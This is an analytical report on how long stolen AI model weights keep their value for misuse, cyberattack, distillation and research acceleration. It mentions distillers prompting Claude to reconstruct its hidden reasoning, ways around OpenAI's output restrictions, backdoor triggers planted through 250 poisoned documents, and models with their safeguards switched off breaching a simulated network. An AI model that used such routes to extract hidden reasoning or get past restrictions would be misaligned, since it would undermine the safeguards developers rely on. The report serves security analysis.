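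*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) examines 164 publicly known cases of espionage, most of them against American companies and for China's benefit. Five years after a successful theft, the victims' revenue was about 40% lower than that of comparable firms in the same industry. Failed attempts had no such effect. The losses were greatest in industries that spend little on research, where technology probably changes slowly and a stolen secret stays valuable for longer. Kao and Tadepalli call this evidence suggestive, because firms in those industries may also be worse at inventing a replacement. The sample excludes thefts that were never detected or made public.

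### Where the comparison with AI fails

These cases support the argument that a stolen model would become outdated if the thief only copied. They are weaker evidence about how long it would stay useful, because most of the Soviet delay came from manufacturing. Engineers took years to turn an American design into a working machine, and factories never built many of the machines in the numbers customers needed. A thief who has chips can run a stolen model without manufacturing anything.

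East Germany's results also seem to contradict the formula for the gain from a stolen model, in which a thief far behind gains the most. The formula describes a finished model that works equally well for anyone who can run it. The Stasi delivered documents and samples that engineers had to understand and adapt, which was easier in industries nearly level with the West. A thief who wants to build a successor from stolen weights faces a problem more like East Germany's.

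The main difference from stolen model weights is that none of these stolen goods, including bomb designs, could do research. Computers came closest, because engineers use them to design other computers. CIA analysts found it ironic that the Soviet lag in computing slowed Soviet progress in computer-aided design. But the machines only did the calculations, and the copier's own engineers still had to decide what to build and find out why designs failed. East Germany did less of that work when it received more stolen information. A stolen model that could do part of the work might instead add to the thief's research.

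## Which uses of a stolen model keep their value?

The Soviet Union's stolen bomb design kept its value because a bomb only has to work. The computers it copied lost their value because they had to keep Soviet science and industry level with the West.

A stolen AI model has both relative and absolute value. Its relative value is how far it puts the thief ahead of others, or how much of their lead it removes. Its absolute value is what it lets the thief do, regardless of what anyone else has. The formula for the gain from a theft subtracts one test score from another, so it measures only relative value.

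Sella Nevo directs RAND's Meselson Center, which studied how developers can protect their weights. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, the host asked him whether stolen weights are worth less because newer models will soon surpass them. Nevo said it depends on what the attacker wants or what the defender fears. He agreed that being surpassed matters when countries compete to have the most capable models, though a theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. He was more worried that someone would use a model to "do something terrible". If a model can help with that, he said, he doesn't care that its developer has a better one a few months later.

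"Years" is hard to square with free models that trail the frontier by six or seven months, though it could be right for abilities that free models don't acquire. Nevo's point about misuse also needs a limit. Once a free model offers the same help, the stolen copy is as dangerous as before, but the theft no longer adds to the danger. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its rules for handling dangerous abilities, applies this reasoning. Under it, the company may accept weaker security for a model if less well-protected public models can do much the same.

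### Biological and chemical weapons

Google DeepMind's framework defines levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and recommends how well developers should protect the weights at each level. The current version, 3.1, dates from April 2026. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the company argues that a theft or leak could be highly damaging because defences against some of these threats are difficult to build.

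If a stolen model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen today, it will probably still be able to in two years, however many better models exist by then. Software companies can send a correction to millions of machines overnight, but protecting people from a new disease takes much longer. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020. Britain authorised a vaccine that had gone through large trials almost eleven months later, and vaccinating half the world's people took roughly another year. That was an unusually fast response to a single known virus. A model's ability to help someone make poisons will probably last too, though a chemical attack can't spread from person to person. Governments can control materials and equipment, which the model cannot supply.

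There is less evidence on how much models help. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker than showing that they would. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that some of these harms may be irreversible, which leaves little room to learn from accidents.

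Google DeepMind nevertheless recommends only what it calls security level 2+ for such a model. This is level 2 on RAND's scale with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Earlier versions of the company's framework recommended plain level 2, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI. The company does not recommend a higher level because it thinks the people who would gain the most from the model's help have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it.

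Whoever steals the model may not be the one who misuses it. A state or criminal group could sell the stolen weights, publish them or lose them to someone else.

The developer would also be unable to see how people use a stolen copy. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, which it could not have done to someone running a stolen copy.

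### Cyber operations

Help with computer attacks should lose its value faster, because defenders can use AI models too. An attacker can exploit a flaw in a program until the machine's owner installs a patch that fixes it. Defenders who run the same model as the thief on the same program will find many of the same flaws, and a newer model should find more. Once they have patched those flaws, the thief's copy will have few left to find there. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), adds that defenders can use AI to detect intruders and automate their response.

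Google DeepMind makes a similar argument. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks, but it expects automated defence and social adaptation to reduce the damage after a theft. It therefore considers security above level 2+ probably unwarranted, given that it would hinder innovation.

Andrew Lohn, who leads a team working on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, is less confident that defenders will keep up. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) said that AI can help write patches but that getting them into real systems is the hard part. Operators cannot easily shut down or restart some systems, and a patch occasionally crashes the computers it is meant to protect. Meanwhile, attackers can study the patch to work out what it fixes and attack whoever has not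 installed it, and AI speeds this up. Lohn thinks it is not yet clear whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

Lohn also explained why a restricted model is a target, using the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. New Zealand's NCSC reports in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that, according to Anthropic, the model can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks. Lohn said that China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but that leading models were starting to provide a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. Because outsiders could not try Mythos, China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. The companies also held a backlog of thousands of newly found, unfixed flaws.

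A list of software vulnerabilities loses value with every patch. Stolen model weights would keep their value longer, because the thief could run the model on any program, including one written after the theft.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the latest measurement of such abilities, from December 2026. Models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated network representing a company that does sensitive research. UK AISI planted no route through it. The models began with access to the network but no login, and had to take administrator control of its research section. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost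 $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result is a better guide to what a thief could do than to what a customer could. The attack was also easier than a real one would be, because no human defenders were watching, some Windows protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models more access than UK AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

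In April, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier test, which simulated a small, weakly defended company network. Someone who stole it then would have been well behind the best attackers by December, but could still have used it against networks as weak as the one in the test.

### How quickly defenders adapt

Suppose a company's network has 100 flaws that a stolen model could find, and its staff fix half of the remaining flaws every month. After six months, each flaw has a 1 in 64 chance of remaining, but there is about a 79% chance that at least one does. After a year, that chance is about 2%. If the staff instead take three months to fix half of the remaining flaws, at least one almost certainly remains after a year. Attackers often need several flaws at once, so the actual danger is lower, but it depends heavily on how fast people install patches.

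Defenders can be slow to install fixes even when the threat is public. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack locked the files on more than 200,000 computers, although Microsoft had released a patch two months before. The attack used a tool that hackers had published and, most experts believe, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Six weeks later, attackers used the same tool in NotPetya, which did billions of dollars of damage.

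After the Zero Energy test, Haigh advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours and to take offline any old systems they cannot patch or monitor, though he acknowledged that none of this advice was new. In *The AI shift in cyber risk*, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand wrote that they expected frontier models to transform attack and defence within months. The NCSC considers it almost certain that a divide will open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that do not.

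Defenders cannot always use the best model either. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigators because their work resembled an attack. The investigators used open-weight models instead, CBS News reported. A thief who had removed the safeguards from his copy would not be blocked this way.

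The time between a dangerous ability first appearing at the frontier and appearing in a free model gives society a chance to prepare. A thief has the ability at once. Let A be the number of months that defenders need to make the ability harmless, and L the number of months until a free model has it. Without the theft, the thief could use the ability from month L until month A, or never if A is shorter. With the theft, he can use it from the start until month A. So the theft adds:

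extra months of danger = the smaller of A and L

The adaptation times in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how the result changes.

| Case | Months defenders need (A) | Months until a free model has the ability (L) | Extra months of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on an organisation that patches quickly | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Cyberattack on an organisation that patches slowly | 24 | 6 | 6 |
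| Biological weapon, free models gain the ability | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Biological weapon, free models never gain the ability | 60 | never | 60 |

If open-weight models gain an ability within six months of a theft, the theft adds at most six months of danger from the thief, however slowly defences improve. Security against theft therefore matters most for abilities that developers of open-weight models can't reproduce or choose to leave out. Even six months can matter a great deal in biology, where one attack could do irreversible harm.

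Developers can also give defenders a head start. Lohn recommends more early access of the kind Anthropic offered with Mythos Preview, so that organisations can find and fix their flaws before attackers have a comparable model. Someone who steals the model during this period removes that head start.

Cyber abilities will spread even without theft, according to a guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. It treats Mythos as one example of a type of ability that other developers will also reach, and cites the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group's claimed progress on a system for finding flaws.

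### Surveillance, influence and war

A government that wants to monitor its population needs a model good enough to transcribe, translate and sort large numbers of messages. A stolen model stays just as good at this when better ones appear, but the government can download a suitable model for free, so the cost of running it matters more. Reading the messages of 10 million people, at 5,000 tokens per person per day, would mean processing 50 billion tokens a day. Nevo put the cost of running a language model at usually less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, or up to $250,000 a day for this volume. A small free model would do most of the sorting for far less, and the stolen one would be useful mainly for the few cases that need careful analysis.

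Intelligence agencies also store messages that they cannot yet read. According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of a Financial Times story, the NSA has warned that unpublished discoveries by AI companies seriously threaten encryption. American officials added that the danger was neither immediate nor general. If a stolen model could help break a common method of encryption, people could switch to a stronger one, but that would not protect messages an agency had already collected.

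Google DeepMind also covers models that can change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. It recommends level 2+ for these too, reasoning that the harm would build up more slowly and society could defend itself. It calls this part of its framework exploratory.

A stolen model that sorts intelligence reports or plans supply routes helps an army even if the enemy has a better one. In contests where each side reacts to the other, such as jamming radios or getting drones past defences, a stolen model loses value as the enemy's models improve. Armed forces also take a long time to test new equipment, so the model may be out of date before officers are ready to rely on it.

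Thieves may also have reasons not to trust a stolen model. Lohn told the commission that China's leaders worry that developers can build their own worldviews into a model, or hidden triggers that change its behaviour. He cited American research in which 250 planted documents in the training data were enough to create such a trigger. A thief cannot easily prove that a stolen model has no hidden triggers. This problem affects any sensitive use of stolen weights, and may be one reason Lohn called China's incentives to steal American AI mixed.

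### Resale and study of the model

A stolen model probably loses its commercial value fastest, because customers can switch to a better or cheaper one. Lohn said that free Chinese models already undercut the market for American AI services, and that even major American companies use these models because they can run them on their own servers. Anyone selling access to a stolen model would have to compete with them, and could not openly say what was for sale. A state that wanted to hurt the developer could instead publish the weights for free, which could take customers from the developer until it released its next model.

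The thief can also test his copy for weaknesses as often as he likes, without the developer noticing, and then exploit them in the version that customers use. If a bank relies on the same model to detect intruders, he can rehearse an attack until the model misses it. These findings lose value when the developer replaces the model, though some may carry over if the replacement started from the same weights. What he learns from the weights about the developer's methods could stay useful for longer, because he can apply it to his own models.

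## How much of the method for building models can be learned from the weights?

A thief who wants to build better models without relying on the stolen one to do the research needs to know the developer's methods. Some of these methods leave traces in the weights, and the thief can also use the stolen model to help train others.

In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) compare stealing weights with stealing algorithmic insights. A thief cannot run the insights but can reuse them in every later model. The researchers call this reusability a "generative advantage" and consider some insights, in some respects, more strategically valuable than any single model.

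By one estimate, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a nearly threefold saving each year. At that pace, a thief who is a year behind on methods and obtains all of them could train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power.

A training recipe is valuable only to a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to use it, or who can sell it to someone who does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this point about insights, not weights. Using weights also takes chips, but far fewer. RAND's comparison is a reasoned judgment rather than a measurement. Only one of the 20 experts RAND consulted, mostly security specialists, had expertise in AI research, and the report does not try to value any particular theft.

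### How long an insight lasts

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "shelf life" for how long an insight gives its holder an advantage over others. The advantage can end when someone else discovers the insight or a better technique replaces it. Some insights last only weeks, while others might last years.

Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017. A thief who had stolen it earlier could have improved every language model he trained afterwards, though he would not have gained a model. His advantage over other developers would have shrunk once they read the paper, although the method still works today.

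Insights therefore stay useful longer than weights. A better model replaces an older one outright, but a better way to filter data usually adds to last year's improvement in the network's design. Even so, a thief who stole all of the developer's methods and then found nothing new himself would be a year behind again after a year. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner nevertheless argues that developers should protect insights first.

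### What an expert can read in the file

Banerjee thinks stolen weights reveal the model's architecture "but not much else". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write in a footnote that weights can also reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them. The table lists examples of insights from their report and how much of each a thief could recover from the weights.

| Insight | What it does | What the weights show |
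|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts design | Sends each token through only a few of the network's many parts, which saves computation | Nearly everything, including the number and size of the parts |
| Balance between model size and training data | Gets the best model from a fixed amount of computing power | The size of the model, but not the amount of data |
| Choice of training algorithm | Turns prediction errors into changes to the weights | Very little |
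| Data filtering | Removes duplicates and poor text | Traces, such as passages the model can recite |
| Post-training recipe | Teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems | The resulting behaviour, but not the tasks or the order of the steps |
| Faster software for running the model | Reduces the cost of each answer | Nothing |

The thief would learn more by copying a training checkpoint, which developers save during a run so that they can restart it after a failure. Besides the weights, a checkpoint usually holds two running averages for each weight, which the training algorithm uses to decide how to change that weight next. The thief could use these to identify the kind of algorithm and to resume the run.

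The architecture is probably the easiest part of the method to learn without stealing the weights. Developers of open-weight models publish theirs, and outsiders can sometimes infer part of a closed model's design from its answers and speed. The stolen weights are most useful where the developer has departed from public practice. They show which design the developer settled on after many experiments, but not which designs failed or why.

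### Models that know their developer's secrets

Banerjee argues that a thief could learn much more from the weights if OpenAI trained a model on its internal documents. Some of the company's trade secrets would then end up in the weights, he says, and the thief could get them by asking the model. The same could happen with online learning, in which a model's weights keep changing as it takes in new material. A copy stolen in June might then contain what researchers had discussed with the model in May.

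A commenter on Banerjee's post doubted that current models were trained on the insights used to build them, or that a thief could extract those insights even if they were. Banerjee gives no example of anyone extracting such secrets from a model, but research on memorisation suggests that he could be partly right. Language models can reproduce text that appeared many times in their training data, but they are much less reliable on facts that appeared once. A recipe that appears in hundreds of internal documents might therefore be recoverable from the weights, while a note about one failed experiment probably would not.

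The thief would also struggle to tell which of the training methods the model described were real, because a model can make up plausible ones. He could test them by experiment, and even a list of promising ideas would save him some work. But a developer can keep the documents out of the weights by storing them in a separate database and giving the model the relevant pages with each question, so someone who stole only the weights would not get the documents.

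Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the algorithmic secrets too. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) describes two thefts, neither involving weights, that show how exposed the rest of the pipeline is. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies.

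### Training the copy further

A thief who learns nothing about the developer's methods can still build on the stolen model, as Toner told the senators. A strong starting model helps most in the part of post-training where the model attempts problems that a program can grade and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. A model can learn only from problems that it sometimes solves. To produce 100 correct solutions to a type of hard problem, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs about 100,000 attempts, while a stolen model that succeeds once in ten needs about 1,000. The thief saves 99% of the computation and can move on to harder problems sooner.

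This advantage fades as free models improve, just as it does for ordinary use, because the thief could start from a free model instead. It also doesn't carry over easily to a larger successor, because weights fit only the network they came from and developers usually train a much larger model from scratch. The stolen copy can still serve as a teacher for that model.

### Why weights make a better teacher than answers

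In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. Toner explains that Google researchers developed the original method in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and that companies now mostly use the term for having one language model write training data for another. In the original method, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer. A customer who distils a closed language model usually sees only the text it produces, not those probabilities.

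Suppose the teacher gives a 60% probability to one next token, 30% to a second and 10% to a third. Each answer shows only one of these tokens. A customer would have to ask about 900 times to estimate the 10% to within about one percentage point, whereas a thief with the weights can read all three probabilities from one calculation. The practical advantage is much smaller than 900 to one, because a student is trained on many similar sentences and learns roughly the right probabilities from them.

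The thief can also read the model's reasoning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, notes that many American developers hide the step-by-step reasoning their models write before answering, because rivals could train on it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek tried to get round this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Such a reconstruction may differ from the original reasoning, which a thief who runs the model himself can see.

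AI companies may also deliberately give worse answers to customers they suspect of distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies advised them to alter their responses to such customers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that companies can also limit how deeply the model reasons for these customers, or switch them to a weaker model without telling them. None of these defences affects a stolen copy.

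It is hard to say how much better a student model trained from the weights would be than one trained only on outputs. CNAS points out that measuring the benefit of ordinary distillation would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Adding a student trained from the weights would require a third run. The thief gets all the training material a customer gets and more, but has to run the stolen model on his own chips.

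### What outputs alone gave Chinese companies

Chinese companies' alleged distillation of American models gives some idea of how far a rival can get without the weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* reports that in June Anthropic told American officials that operators linked to Alibaba had run a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

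CNAS quotes an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the first three campaigns yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens from about 16 million exchanges. That is roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on 6.4 billion tokens of example answers. The table applies Lambert's rate to each company, though the length of the exchanges probably varied.

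| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 122 to 325 billion | 19 to 51 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 270 to 720 billion | 42 to 113 |

The first three companies collected, on average, 8 to 21 times as much data from Claude as DeepSeek used for R1, although CNAS claims that their total, even divided among them, was orders of magnitude larger. The amounts were very unequal, and DeepSeek, one of the three, collected less from Claude than it had used to fine-tune R1. It may have collected more elsewhere. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

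Anthropic reported that DeepSeek went beyond copying Claude's answers and used Claude to grade answers during training. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) adds StepFun and Z.ai to the list of distillers. It calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and says that it makes development much faster and cheaper. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek had already said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

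The agencies write in the advisory that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1 came out. The list may refer to later versions of V3, which DeepSeek kept updating, but the agencies' dates would still be wrong.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry rejected the accusation of wrongdoing more clearly than it denied that the distillation took place. A foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to its own technological strength, according to AP's *China Hits Back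 at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP.

Five months earlier, Toner had given the Senate a more cautious account than the agencies did. She sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but doubts that distillation is the only or even the main reason they are so close behind. She also calls their scientists innovative. CNAS considers distillation a major threat but concedes that test scores cannot show how much it helps. Chinese models do comparatively well on scientific and programming tests and worse on abstract puzzles. That could be because technical skills are easier to distil, or because Chinese companies use their limited computing power on the skills they can sell.

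### What the weights would add

Models trained on another model's outputs seem to have stayed behind the models they learned from. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, yet Kimi K3 trailed the newest frontier models in the British and American cyberattack tests. They also say that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable as the older GPT-5.2. It is unclear how much of the distilled data went into GLM-5.2, so this is only a hint that training on outputs alone leaves a gap of several months. Someone who stole the weights of GPT-5.5 would have had that model immediately.

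A company able to train its own frontier model would not need many more chips to use the copy as a teacher. In the earlier example of a model trained on ten trillion tokens, training took as much computation as writing 30 trillion tokens. Writing 400 billion tokens, the most that Lambert's estimate allows for Anthropic's first three campaigns, would take about 1.3% of that.

The stolen copy would be worse to distil from in one respect, because it stays the same while customers can move to each new release, as MiniMax did. A company that already distils successfully might therefore gain little from stealing a model that is on sale, beyond the hidden reasoning and the full probabilities. It would gain much more from stealing a model that only the developer can query, which it could not distil through fraudulent accounts. Other companies in the same country could benefit without receiving the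 stolen file. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil them from the Chinese model.

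## How much AI research can current models do?

A thief who cannot read the developer's methods in the weights might use the stolen model to rediscover them. How well that would work depends on the model's progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with the model's help than without it. Suppose a company's researchers, working without the model, need eight months to find improvements that halve the computing power required for a given result. With a multiplier of 2 they would need four months, and with 1.2 almost seven.

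AI researchers write code, run experiments that someone has already specified, and choose what to investigate next. A model may be very good at one of these tasks and poor at another, and the slowest task then limits how fast the whole project can go. The table shows a project that takes 100 working days without AI, with an assumed split of 40, 30 and 30 days across the three tasks.

| What the model helps with | Days on code | Days on specified experiments | Days on choosing and judging | Total days | Speed-up |
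|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Code, ten times faster | 4 | 30 | 30 | 64 | 1.6 |
| Code and experiments, ten times faster | 4 | 3 | 30 | 37 | 2.7 |
| The same, and choosing twice as fast | 4 | 3 | 15 | 22 | 4.5 |

Even a model that did the coding and experiments instantly would speed this project up only 3.3 times. The table also leaves out time spent waiting for chips. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so a team that finishes twice as many projects usually makes less than twice as much progress.

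### Code and well-specified experiments

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because counting lines ignores their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 members of its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

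There are good reasons to distrust such polls. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Tools have improved greatly since, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

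Tests with a fixed score give firmer evidence. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Anthropic's agents (models that use tools to work through long tasks by themselves) also worked on an AI safety problem, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the strong model's results under weak supervision and its results after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment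 themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

### Research without a score to aim at

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that came with no score. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data a model was prepared for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips for each question. The original authors then marked its papers as if reviewing for the conference.

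The human authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, which surprised most of the collaborators who had made predictions beforehand. But the agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents consulted AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human authors, and mostly responded to these by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, the result was similar.

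The experiment covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. A thief today could also steal a stronger model than either of those tested. The largest uncertainty, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, is how much of frontier AI development consists of open-ended research. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, the experiment that produced the two rejected papers tested a skill that developers need only occasionally.

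Someone still has to decide which score to improve. Anthropic tested a small part of this using 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn in an investigation. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the investigation turned out, judged whether that step was better than the researcher's. It preferred Mythos Preview's step in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the test shows that the models improved but not that Claude has better judgement than researchers.

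### How much work the developers hand over

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the model does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5.

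According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 groups at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude assigned the ratings. If Claude overrates its own contribution, the index will be too high. The index's rise from February to August is probably more reliable than its level in either month, provided Anthropic rated both months the same way.

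The index does not measure speed. If the 26% took no human time and Claude gave no help with the rest, research would go about 1.35 times faster. If the other 74% also went 1.5 times faster, research would go about twice as fast.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also announced that month that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

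OpenAI's figures also show how much the agents depend on people. Over the previous six months, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI had also acquired much more computing power, so it can't attribute the whole increase to agents. It expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures suggest.

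### How much faster research now goes

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report came closest to stating a multiplier. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe it was twice as fast as it would be without AI. According to Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Anthropic had acknowledged by early November that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025.

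The two statements are compatible because they make different comparisons. A company can double its pace partly by hiring people and buying chips. METR has tried to separate these causes in a report on Anthropic, using non-public data. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the report's conclusion that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration of late 2025, and its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

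The November statement and METR's guess give a rough multiplier. Suppose Anthropic's models improved by 10 points a year in 2024–2025 and now improve by 20. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 12 points, and 20 divided by 12 is 1.7. But some of the improvement comes from training with more computing power. If that accounts for 5 points in both periods, research contributes 15 points with AI and 7 without, and the multiplier is 2.1.

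This calculation relies on an acceleration that outsiders cannot check. METR used Anthropic's internal index of ability, while Epoch AI's public index has kept rising by 14 points a year. Anthropic may have sped up without the whole frontier doing so, or the two indexes may measure different skills. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post from September 2026, Naam argued that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's later report is evidence of faster progress at one company.

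### Does the speed-up feed on itself?

A multiplier of 2 would let a thief sustain a faster pace. A larger worry is that each improved model would speed up work on the next, so the pace would keep rising. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a self-sustaining acceleration if it needs no growth in staff or computing power. Full automation of research would not guarantee it, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the models' ability to find them.

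They describe a loop in which better algorithms make a model more capable, a more capable model adds to research effort, and more research effort finds better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of three responses:

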